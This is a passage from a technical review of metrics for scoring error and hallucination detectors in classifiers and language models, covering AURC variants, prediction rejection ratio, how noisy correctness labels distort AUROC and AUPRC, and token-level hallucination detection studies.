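| BREEDS (photographs in 13 broad classes) | 6.86 | 6.89 | 6.31 |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue samples) | 8.13 | 5.64 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.6 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93 | 4.56 | 4.75 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.44 | 3.40 | 3.38 |

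On the tissue samples, DeepGamblers training with dropout cut silent failures by more than half compared with the plain softmax probability. AUGRC alone can't show whether the classifier made fewer errors or the score ranked them better. The advantage disappeared on a second test set of tissue samples that differed from the training images, where DeepGamblers with dropout had an AUGRC of 149 and the softmax probability had 91.

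The top three methods changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC. To check whether this depended on the particular test images, Traub and colleagues resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks, and they found that the order under each metric was stable.

However, some of the changes in rank came from tuning. For the main comparison, the team chose some training settings separately for each metric, so the two rankings could use different trained classifiers for the same method. On BREEDS, the entropy score of a DeepGamblers classifier ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When both metrics used the same settings, it ranked first by AURC and second by AUGRC. With equal settings, the two metrics had the same top three methods as each other on four of the six datasets, although the order may differ. On CIFAR-10, one of the two exceptions, DG-Res ranked eighth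 by AURC and third by AUGRC.

### Taking accuracy out again

Jaeger and colleagues want the metric to reflect the model's accuracy, but researchers who study only the detector often want to remove the effect of accuracy. The accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the accepted outputs against the share rejected, doesn't remove it. This curve is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed, so its area is 1 − AURC.

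Normalized AURC goes further by placing AURC between a perfect ranking and a random one:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (π − AURC of a perfect ranking)

A perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) call this ratio relative AURC and use it for a task where errors are very common. Their model identifies molecules from mass spectra by ranking candidate structures, and its first choice is wrong for 87% of spectra. At that error rate, even a perfect detector would have an AURC of about 0.60. The error rate is 52% if an output counts as correct whenever the right molecule is among the first 20 candidates.

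One of their scores, the entropy of the candidate probabilities averaged over five models, has a NAURC of 0.35 under the strict definition and 0.36 under the loose one. These correspond to AURCs of about 0.69 and 0.30. The AURC is much better under the loose definition mainly because the error rate is lower, rather than because the score works better.

NAURC still depends on the base rate to some extent. The two classifiers that Richardson and colleagues used to test partial AUROC show this, since both have an AUROC of 0.80 at any base rate. The formulas for their ROC curves give these values:

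| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC at a base rate of 50% (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| NAURC at a base rate of 50% (lower is better) | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| NAURC at a base rate of 10% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| NAURC at a base rate of 1% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The base rate matters much less than it did for AUPRC. However, AUPRC and AURC favour different classifiers. The first classifier puts many errors at the top of the risk ranking, which improves its AUPRC, but it also leaves many among the safest outputs, which worsens its AURC. For a fixed model, NAURC only rescales AURC, so Traub and colleagues' objection about confident errors also applies to it. Applying the same normalization to AUGRC cancels accuracy and gives 2 · (1 − AUROC).

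The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) can be limited to the part of the ranking that a user would reject. For a maximum rejection rate of, say, 30%, an evaluator plots the error rate of the remaining outputs as the share rejected grows from 0 to 30%, and takes the area under this curve for the detector, for a random ranking and for a perfect one:

PRR = (random area − detector's area) / (random area − perfect area)

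A PRR of 0.5 means the detector achieved half of the possible reduction in errors. Over the full range from 0 to 100%, PRR equals 1 − NAURC.

### Function calls: three metrics, three parts of the ranking

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared detectors by all of these metrics. A function call is a piece of code with which a language model makes other software act, for example to transfer money, so it is useful to catch a wrong call before it runs. They tested eight language models on ten overlapping sets of requests. These are the means over the eight models on a set that combines four kinds of task:

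| Score | AUROC | NAURC (lower is better) | PRR up to 30% | PRR up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of −log p over all tokens | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| The same sum over meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy of ten more calls | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Meaningful tokens are those that decide what the call does, such as function names and argument values, as opposed to brackets that the format requires. Restricting the sum to these tokens raised PRR on all ten sets at both rejection rates. It also improved NAURC on seven sets, left it unchanged on two and worsened it slightly on one. But when Ye and colleagues compared AUROCs model by model, the median difference favoured the restricted sum on four sets and the full sum on four, and was zero on two. None of these differences was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues attribute the disagreement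 to how much of the ranking each metric covers, since PRR covers only the most uncertain 30% or 50% of calls and AUROC covers all of them.

That may be right, but the PRR results are means over the models and the AUROC results are medians, so the two aren't directly comparable. The restricted sum also had the higher mean AUROC on nine sets and tied on the tenth. With only eight models, large gains on one or two can raise the mean without changing the median, so showing that the metrics really disagree would require median differences in PRR. Ye and colleagues didn't run a significance test on the number of wins because the ten sets share many requests and so aren't independent confirmations.

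Semantic entropy gives better evidence of a disagreement, because here the means themselves conflict. Compared with the sum over all tokens, it had a lower mean AUROC on all ten sets but a higher PRR up to 30% on all eight sets without unanswerable requests. The PRR gaps, 0.02 to 0.04, were small given the uncertainty for each model. By NAURC, though, semantic entropy did much worse than the sum.

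A likely reason is the confident confabulation that Lawal and colleagues described. When a model writes the same wrong call every time, semantic entropy is as low as it can be, so the call is ranked among the safest. NAURC penalises this heavily, whereas PRR up to 30% is barely affected by it. Preferring semantic entropy to the plain sum is therefore reasonable for a team that will hold back the riskiest tenth of calls, but not for one that will run only the safest tenth.

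These ratios don't measure how many errors remain. On the hardest of the four tasks, 79% of calls were correct. Holding back the 30% of calls with the highest restricted sums raised accuracy to 86% among the calls that ran, so the detector caught about half of the errors.

### Errors with unequal costs

In their usual form, all of these areas treat every error alike. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *UtilityBench* that two systems have the same AURC whenever their rankings have right and wrong outputs in the same positions, regardless of how much harm each error would do. AURC can't distinguish two such systems even if one is most confident about a wrong medicine dose and the other about a wrong film date. The same is true of AUROC, AUPRC and AUGRC when errors are scored as 0 or 1.

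Traub and colleagues' definition of generalized risk does allow other error values, and Lei and colleagues accept that this partly solves the problem. In the list of ten outputs, suppose one error has a value of 20 and the other two have a value of 1 each. If the largest error is ranked fourth safest, the average value of accepted errors is 1.44 per output. If it is ranked riskiest, the average is 0.30. The formula with AUROC no longer holds because AUROC doesn't account for error values.

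The best ranking also changes when some errors are more harmful than others. Reviewers should then start with the outputs that have the highest expected harm, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. Lei and colleagues derive a similar rule for when a model should answer. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L and a needless refusal loses C, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With C = 2, this threshold is 40% when L = 4 and 86% when L = 20.

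To measure this, they built a benchmark of 15,000 questions, half of which a model should refuse to answer. Language models estimated how serious an error on each question would be by repeatedly picking the most and least serious of four. At each cut-off, their metric, UtilityAUC, keeps the most confident responses and replaces the rest with refusals. It averages the resulting value over all cut-offs, then rescales the average so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 1.

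Three of the 20 models that Lei and colleagues tested answered about 61% of the answerable questions correctly, but their UtilityAUCs were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. Costs may explain only part of this, because the model with 0.82 was also the best of the three at refusing questions that had no proper answer. The main comparison used only two scores, one for answering and one for refusing, so it didn't test how well the models rank their answers by confidence. On a subset of 3,000 questions, using the confidence that five models stated in words raised UtilityAUC by 0.03 to 0.07.

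The result also depends on the estimates of how much harm each error causes. On 1,500 of the questions, the language models' ranking of errors by harm had a correlation of 0.71 with that of 25 human annotators. That is reasonable agreement, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on who acts on it, and benchmark questions rarely include that information.

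## Hallucination detectors re-tested with better correctness labels

Every metric described so far compares a detector's ranking with correctness labels and treats those labels as true. In image datasets, few labels are wrong. For free text, a program usually has to decide whether each of several thousand answers matches a reference answer. In 2025, three groups of researchers studied how accurate these programs are and found that labelling mistakes can change both a detector's AUROC and its rank among other detectors.

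### Semantic entropy

All three groups tested semantic entropy, a score that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed to find confabulations. By this they mean claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that the model may answer differently when asked again. For example, a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant once and a wrong one the next time. Computing the score takes three steps:

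- Draw ten answers to the same question.
- Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model or a specialised classifier checks. "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up in one group.
- Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

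Here p(c) is the probability of group c. When a model's probabilities aren't available, Farquhar and colleagues use the share of answers in each group. With ten answers, the entropy is then 0 if all agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all differ. Naive entropy omits the grouping, so it can be high when a model phrases one answer in many ways.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models. Its mean AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. It also had the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so accuracy improved most when the system refused the questions with the highest scores. On 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, the version of semantic entropy that doesn't use probabilities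 had the highest AUROC and the largest area under the accuracy-rejection curve, but it had the highest accuracy only until the system had refused 20% of the questions.

Farquhar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on how well semantic entropy finds confabulations, because the labels count every wrong answer as an error, including those that a model repeats each time, which semantic entropy can't find. But these results are the relevant ones for a user who wants to catch all errors.

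The results also depend on how the answers were labelled. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists two rules for labelling answers that Farquhar and colleagues used, a word-overlap score with a threshold of 0.3 and a language model acting as judge. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reprints the judge's prompt, in which the model must answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one. Farquhar and colleagues also checked their labels against human ratings. Many other papers relied on word overlap alone.

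### What word overlap gets wrong

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested how much the choice of correctness labels matters. They had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD, and labelled every answer in two ways.

The first was ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers originally developed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and computes

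ROUGE-L = 2 · shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Answers scoring below 0.3 counted as hallucinated. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference answer was "1813". The model gave the year in a correct 12-word sentence, which scores 2/13, or 0.15, and so counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer passes only if it has at most five words. Wrong answers can also pass. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes".

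For the second set of labels, GPT-4o-mini judged each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as hallucinations. Three people then rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions:

| Labeller | Precision for hallucinations | Recall for hallucinations | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

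These figures are consistent with a sample of 70 hallucinated and 130 correct answers. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In such a sample, ROUGE and the judge would each have caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but ROUGE would also have marked 100 of the 130 correct answers as hallucinated, compared with 24 for the judge.

Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to study cases where the two labellers disagreed, so neither rate should be read as typical. (The sample must also include many cases where they agreed. Otherwise only one of them could have caught each hallucination, and the two recalls would add up to 1.)

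### How far the scores fell

With ROUGE labels, 92% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions were hallucinated. With the judge's labels, 61% were. These are the AUROCs of four detectors and of answer length alone, for models that saw no example answers in the prompt:

| Score | Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE labels | Mistral on NQ-Open, judge labels | Llama, mean of three datasets, ROUGE labels | Llama, mean of three datasets, judge labels |
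|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

Perplexity is high when a model gives its own words low probabilities on average. EigenScore measures how much the internal activations differ between ten answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions one answer's activations spread over. Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank to detect hallucinations, and it would have looked successful if they had used only ROUGE labels.

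The largest drop the paper highlights, 45.9% for perplexity, is a percentage of the lower score, 0.584. As a percentage of the score with ROUGE labels, 0.852, the drop is 31%. For Llama, the differences were smaller, and perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher with the judge's labels.

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector on average for both models. The ROUGE formula makes it hard for a long answer to reach 0.3 against a short reference. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthened them without adding claims. Four repetitions raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

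Answer length still helped somewhat to detect errors under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In a second experiment, where the prompt included five examples of short answers, the mean length of ten sampled answers had an average AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the standard deviation of the lengths reached 0.751, compared with 0.747 for EigenScore and 0.773 for semantic entropy. If a new detector can't clearly beat answer length, it is probably not worth generating ten extra answers to use it, but semantic entropy did beat length on average for both models.

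Adding examples to the prompt also narrowed the AUROC gap between the two sets of labels. For Llama, EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.077 higher with ROUGE labels than with the judge's when the prompt had no examples, but only 0.015 higher when it had five. ROUGE penalises length less when answers are shorter.

Changing the correctness labels also changes the base rate, and with it AUPRC's chance level. AUPRC fell even further than AUROC in many cases, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign of a larger discrepancy. But for semantic entropy on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, the chance level fell more (from 0.922 to 0.610) than AUPRC itself did (from 0.956 to 0.725).

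Some of these AUPRCs can't be right if hallucinated answers are the positive class. When 92.2% of answers are hallucinated, the lowest possible AUPRC is about 0.78 by the formula of Boyd and colleagues, but the value for eRank is 0.658. The AUROCs are therefore the safer evidence from this study.

### When the detector and the labels share a bias

Santilli and colleagues explain why some detectors lose more than others when the labels change. They distinguish labelling mistakes that are unrelated to a detector's scores from those that correlate with them. Unrelated mistakes pull every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected order of the detectors unchanged, whereas correlated mistakes can change that order.

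Answer length can cause such a correlation. One common detector multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of error. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty, so the detector rates the longer answer as riskier. ROUGE also marks long answers as wrong too often, so agreeing with ROUGE's mistakes inflates the detector's measured performance.

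A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Take 1,000 answers, of which half are correct, and suppose half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are long. The labeller marks every wrong answer as an error, but also every long correct answer. It therefore marks 750 errors, 500 of them long, and leaves 250 short correct answers. These are the measured AUROCs of two detectors:

| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
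|---|---|---|
| Flags long answers | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Ranks every wrong answer above every correct one | 1.00 | 0.83 |

With these labels, a useless detector scores as well as a perfect one. The useless detector's score rises because two thirds of the answers marked as errors are long, while none of those marked as correct are. The perfect detector's score falls because 250 of the answers marked as errors are actually correct, and it does not separate them from other correct answers.

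Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect in eight detectors, using four question sets, four models and seven ways of labelling answers. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Baselines that only count tokens or characters did well when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers.

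To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. A prompted judge (the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5) and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another, matched the human ratings best. Next came a variant of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. This variant doesn't penalise length, but a model can score well on it by listing several answers, one of which is right.

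Length ranked low in this study, which seems to conflict with the results of Janiak and colleagues, where it was a respectable baseline even with a judge's labels. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably made right and wrong answers more similar in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and a model may be less likely to be brief when it can't answer correctly.

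Replacing ROUGE with a judge doesn't rule out shared biases. Santilli and colleagues warn that if one language model both scores the answers and judges them, its mistakes in the two roles are likely to correlate. Vocabulary and writing style could have a similar effect and would be harder to notice than length. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking a judge against human ratings before using it on a new task.

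### Why wrong labels matter most when errors are rare

Even completely random labelling mistakes can badly distort a measured AUROC if errors are rare. Suppose a labeller catches every error but also marks a random share ε of the correct answers as errors. Out of N answers, it marks πN real errors and ε(1 − π)N correct answers, so the share of marked errors that are real is

v = π / (π + ε(1 − π))

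AUROC compares a random marked error with a random answer marked as correct. With probability v, the marked error is real, and the detector ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies. Otherwise both answers are correct, and each is equally likely to rank higher. This gives

measured AUROC = v · true AUROC + (1 − v) / 2

which is a special case of a formula that Santilli and colleagues derive. For ε = 2% and 10,000 answers, the results are:

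| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 5,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct answers marked as errors | 100 | 160 | 196 |
| Measured AUROC of a perfect detector | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Measured AUROC of a detector with a true AUROC of 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Measured AUPRC of a perfect detector | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

The labeller is equally accurate on correct answers in all three columns, but at a base rate of 2%, almost half of the answers it marks as errors are correct, because it has many more correct answers to mislabel. The measured gap between any two detectors also shrinks by half. Their expected order stays the same, but a test set of the same size is less likely to show it.

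Errors that the labeller misses distort a detector's score much less when errors are rare. If the labeller instead misses 2% of the errors and makes no other mistake, only four real errors are among the more than 9,800 answers marked as correct, and a perfect detector still scores above 0.999. When nearly all answers are wrong, missed errors cause most of the distortion.

Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for random mistakes, in which a share p of all labels is flipped:

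measured AUROC = (1 − 2p) · true AUROC + p

With 2% of the correctness labels flipped, a perfect detector would score 0.98 if there were equally many right and wrong answers. If only 2% of the answers were wrong, the same share of flipped labels would reduce its score to 0.75.

Some of their own test sets have few errors. Their judges marked only about 4% of the SQuAD answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as wrong. If the judges wrongly marked 2% of the correct answers, nearly half of the answers marked wrong would be correct, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.76. The 2% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured that rate for these answers. Still, a low AUROC on such a set may be due more to the judges' mistakes than to the detector's.

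Rechecking the marked errors by hand works much better than balancing the test set after labelling. In the example with a 2% base rate, an evaluator would remove every false mark by reading 396 of the 10,000 answers. If the labeller also misses errors, the evaluator would have to check some of the other answers too. Balancing doesn't help, because removing answers marked as correct until both classes are the same size leaves the marked errors unchanged, and half of those marks are still false.

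### Several judges, and tasks that need none

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much someone can improve a detector's ranking by choosing the labels that favour it. They compared rankings based on an average over several judges with rankings based on whichever labelling method favoured each detector most. Perplexity went from being in the top three in 12.5% of cases to 44.4%, and answer length went from 31.2% to 56.2%.

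Part of the disagreement between labels comes from the software. ROUGE-2 and BLEU, two other overlap measures, compare sequences of up to two and four words, respectively. A widely used implementation returns zero if either the answer or the reference is shorter than that maximum. Most reference answers in the question sets have only one or two words, so correct answers can score zero only because the texts are short.

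Their main remedy is to use several judges with different prompts, compute a detector's AUROC against each judge's labels, and average the results. With one judge, the measured AUROC had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about as large as many differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved that deviation, and going beyond ten reduced it little further. Judging every answer in the study cost only about $40.

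However, averaging the AUROCs only reduces the variation between judges. If 2% of answers are wrong and each judge wrongly marks 2% of the correct ones, a perfect detector scores about 0.75 with each judge, and so also on average. Taking a majority vote on each label can do better. If three such judges made their mistakes independently, the vote would wrongly mark only about 0.12% of correct answers, and a perfect detector would score 0.97. Judges tend to share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Ielanskyi and colleagues also used judges from the Llama and Qwen families, which wrote many of the answers, so these judges may share a bias too.

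Their second remedy is to test detectors on tasks where a program can check the answer exactly. They used programming problems with unit tests and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with verifiable constraints. Language-model judges did poorly on COLLIE, since a text can meet the constraints and still mean something quite different from the reference. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, ranked the detectors in an order similar to the one from the exact checks.

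These tasks avoid wrong labels, but a detector that finds faulty code may not find false claims. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that no detector was best on every kind of task. They also tested whether uncertainty rises when a question has no answer or when the words of the source text are shuffled. Such tests need no correctness labels, but they don't directly measure how well a detector finds wrong answers.

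To combine these results, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrow the Elo rating from chess. Each match compares two detectors on one combination of dataset and model, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A detector rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of beating it. Elo ratings make it possible to compare detectors that were tested on partly different tasks, but a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. The rating is therefore useful for choosing a detector to try first, but it doesn't measure how many errors that detector will find.

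### What recent papers report

Researchers report such results differently across the re-evaluations and a few papers from 2026, though this group is too small to show what is usual in the field. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues use AUROC as their main metric because earlier papers did. They state that hallucinations are the positive class, but their description of the metric doesn't mention the base rate. Lawal and colleagues also preferred AUROC for their endoscopy benchmark. They report the hallucination rate for every model, and because they kept all of the answers, these rates are the models' own rather than the result of balancing.

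Other papers from 2026 report additional metrics alongside AUROC. For example, Yu and colleagues report an AUPRC for each class, and Ye and colleagues report NAURC and PRR.

The reasons researchers give for a metric don't always fit their data. Janiak and colleagues call AUPRC particularly valuable for imbalanced data and suggest that correct answers may be more frequent in hallucination detection. But their judge labeled most of each model's answers to NQ-Open and SQuAD questions as wrong. Their appendix lists the accuracy under each set of labels, so readers can work out the chance levels. Farquhar and colleagues write that AUROC captures both precision and recall, but an AUROC of 0.790 is compatible with almost any precision, depending on the base rate.

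The base rate also depends on how refusals are handled. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues drop them. When the prompt included examples, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. The hallucination rate is 82% with these refusals included and would be 76% without them. AUROC could also change, because refusals tend to be worded alike and may be much easier or harder for a detector to rank than ordinary wrong answers.

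## Finding hallucinated tokens: the unit of scoring and the number of errors

Most hallucination detectors described so far give one score to a whole answer. But a long answer may be wrong in only a few words, and a reader who knows which words can check it faster. Some researchers therefore score every token. Errors then make up a much smaller share of the scored items, even though the answers contain the same mistakes, and the test set looks much larger than it is.

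In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi try to find the exact token where a hallucination starts. A small language model, SmolLM2, answered questions from the PsiloQA dataset without looking anything up. Gupta and Buscaldi compared the answers with reference answers and marked every span that contradicted the reference or contained an invented name. The first token of such a span is an onset, the later ones are continuations, and all other tokens are safe. The test set has 265 onsets, 2,923 continuations and 7,797 safe tokens, so onsets are 2.4% of the total.

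Gupta and Buscaldi's two main detectors use SmolLM2's internal activations at ten layers. The MLP, a small neural network, classifies each token separately from its activations. BERT-CRF passes the whole sequence of activations through BERT, an older language model, and then through a step that penalises impossible label sequences, such as a continuation with no onset before it. They also adapted a method by Ogasa and Arase, which uses the model's attention patterns instead.

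| Detector | Onsets, AUROC | Onsets, AUPRC | Continuations, AUROC | Continuations, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.716 | 0.460 |
| BERT-CRF | 0.895 | 0.362 | 0.735 | 0.446 |
| Ogasa and Arase | 0.931 | 0.371 | not reported | not reported |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.024 | 0.5 | 0.266 |

Continuations are much harder to find than onsets as measured by AUROC. Their AUPRC is higher because its chance level is eleven times as high, so AUPRC alone makes them look easier.

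### What a 15-fold improvement means

Gupta and Buscaldi use AUPRC as their main metric because they consider AUROC too optimistic when classes are imbalanced. They point out that BERT-CRF's AUPRC of 0.362 is 15 times the chance level, and conclude that the detector isolates onsets instead of exploiting how common each class is.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the factor of 15 adds little to it. A detector that had learned only the class frequencies would give every token the same score, and its AUPRC would be 0.024. Any clear lead over chance rules this out, and so does an AUROC of 0.895. The MLP's AUPRC is 14 times the chance level, so the ratio is also only slightly higher for the more elaborate detector. With normally distributed scores, as in the simulation by Richardson and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.90 at this base rate gives an AUPRC of about 0.33, which matches the MLP's.

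The ratio of AUPRC to chance level also tends to favour the dataset with the rarest errors, as with the image sets of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Only 57 of 11,914 tokens (0.48%) are onsets in answers by Mistral, a larger model than SmolLM2. The best detector that used Mistral's own activations had an AUPRC of 0.221, which is 46 times the chance level, compared with 15 times for BERT-CRF on SmolLM2's answers. Yet Gupta and Buscaldi describe Mistral's signal as weaker than SmolLM2's.

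Scoring onsets may also be stricter than users need. Continuations count as negatives here, so a detector that flags the second token of a hallucinated span instead of the first is scored as both missing an error and raising a false alarm, though someone reading the answer would hardly notice the difference.

### The same mistakes at four base rates

Take 100 answers of 200 tokens each, and suppose ten of them contain one wrong passage of five tokens. If each answer has ten sentences and the passage lies within one of them, the base rate can be any of the following. The last column gives the precision of a detector with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 in each unit:

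| Unit of scoring | Errors | Units in total | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | 100 | 10% | 64% |
| Sentence | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 14% |
| Token | 50 | 20,000 | 0.25% | 4% |
| First token of a wrong passage | 10 | 20,000 | 0.05% | 0.8% |

The table shows why an AUPRC for tokens can't be compared with one for answers. It uses the same two rates for every unit, but a real detector's rates would differ too. Suppose a system flags an answer whenever any of its tokens is flagged. If 1% of safe tokens raised false alarms independently, 87% of correct 200-token answers would be flagged. False alarms tend to cluster, so the real share would be lower, but an FPR of 1% per token could still mean a very large number of answers to check.

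The choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also affects the base rate. In some experiments, Gupta and Buscaldi ran SmolLM2's answers through a second model, which splits text in its own way, and trained the detector on that model's activations. If the second model's tokenizer produced a fifth fewer tokens, the same 265 onsets would make up 3.0% of tokens instead of 2.4%. Their table gives token counts only for the models that wrote the answers.

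The base rate also affects F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which Gupta and Buscaldi report at a single operating point. Their best F1 for continuations was 0.80 on TinyLlama's answers, 0.50 on SmolLM2's and 0.46 on Mistral's. Because 57% of TinyLlama's tokens are continuations, flagging every token would already give an F1 of 0.73. Gupta and Buscaldi instead attribute the high F1 on TinyLlama to the large number of continuations giving a detector plenty of data. Flagging every token gives 0.42 on SmolLM2's answers and 0.10 on Mistral's, so the detectors beat this rule by the most on Mistral's answers, where their F1 was lowest.

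### Scoring only the answers that are wrong

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a method for training small language models to score every token of a mathematical solution. Four larger models, called critics, marked the errors in the training data. For the test sets, GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and GPT-5 and o3 marked the wrong passages.

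Min and colleagues computed AUROC and AUPRC from the tokens of incorrect solutions only. On the Math-500 problems, their largest detector, TokenHD-8B, had an AUROC of 0.888 and an AUPRC of 0.754. Gupta and Buscaldi's detectors had about the same AUROC for onsets but less than half the AUPRC. Min and colleagues don't report the share of wrong tokens, but if the scores were normally distributed, their AUROC and AUPRC would fit a share of roughly 25%.

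Leaving out the correct answers raises the base rate. In the example above, keeping only the ten wrong answers leaves 50 wrong tokens among 2,000, or 2.5% instead of 0.25%. The areas also now measure how well a detector locates the mistake in an answer the user already knows is wrong.

Marking suspicious passages can help a model correct its errors. In one experiment, Min and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that its solution was wrong and asked it to try again, up to three times. It corrected 16.9% of the solutions without further help, 19.9% when TokenHD had marked the suspicious passages, and 20.3% when the marks showed the true errors. But a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong also has to deal with false alarms in the correct ones.

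Min and colleagues measure those separately, as the share of tokens in correct solutions that the detector leaves unflagged at a threshold of 0.5. For TokenHD-8B on Math-500, this share is 98.7%. In the example, the 90 correct answers have 18,000 tokens, so flagging 1.3% of them would produce about 230 false alarms. Even if the detector found all 50 wrong tokens and made no other mistake, its precision would be only 18%. How much this would bother a reviewer depends on where the false alarms are, since 230 tokens could be one long passage in each of a few answers or a couple of words in every answer.

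### Graded scores against yes-or-no critics

Min and colleagues also compare TokenHD with the critics. A critic doesn't give graded scores. It marks passages as wrong, so every token gets either 1 or 0. These are the results for TokenHD-8B and the strongest critic, o4-mini, again on incorrect solutions only:

| Test set | F1, o4-mini | F1, TokenHD-8B | AUROC, o4-mini | AUROC, TokenHD-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
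| Math-500 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AIME-2024 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| AIME-2025 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The critic wins every comparison by F1 and loses every one by AUROC. The way AUROC treats yes-or-no scores can explain this. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, shows that if ties count one half, the AUROC of such a detector is the mean of TPR and 1 − FPR, which is its balanced accuracy. Its ROC curve has one real operating point, and software joins that point to the two corners with straight lines. The lines suggest other combinations of TPR and FPR that the detector can't produce. (If ties count nothing, the area is TPR · (1 − FPR) instead. In Muschelli's example the two versions are 0.604 and 0.364, and two commands in the statistics program Stata return one each.)

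AUROC measures a graded detector over its whole ROC curve, but a critic that gives yes-or-no marks, such as o4-mini, has only one operating point. If TokenHD-8B's scores on Math-500 were normally distributed, converting them to yes-or-no marks at the best threshold would lower its AUROC from 0.89 to about 0.80, below o4-mini's 0.85. The critic's operating point would then lie above TokenHD-8B's curve, so at the critic's false positive rate, the critic would find more of the wrong tokens than TokenHD-8B.

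Min and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that graded scores are a real capability, which is true for a user who wants to choose the threshold. But the AUROCs don't show that TokenHD finds more errors than o4-mini at an equal number of false alarms. Comparing their TPRs at o4-mini's FPR would test that directly. AUPRC has a similar problem with yes-or-no scores, and its value also depends on how the software joins the points on the precision-recall curve.

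### How many errors the test set contains

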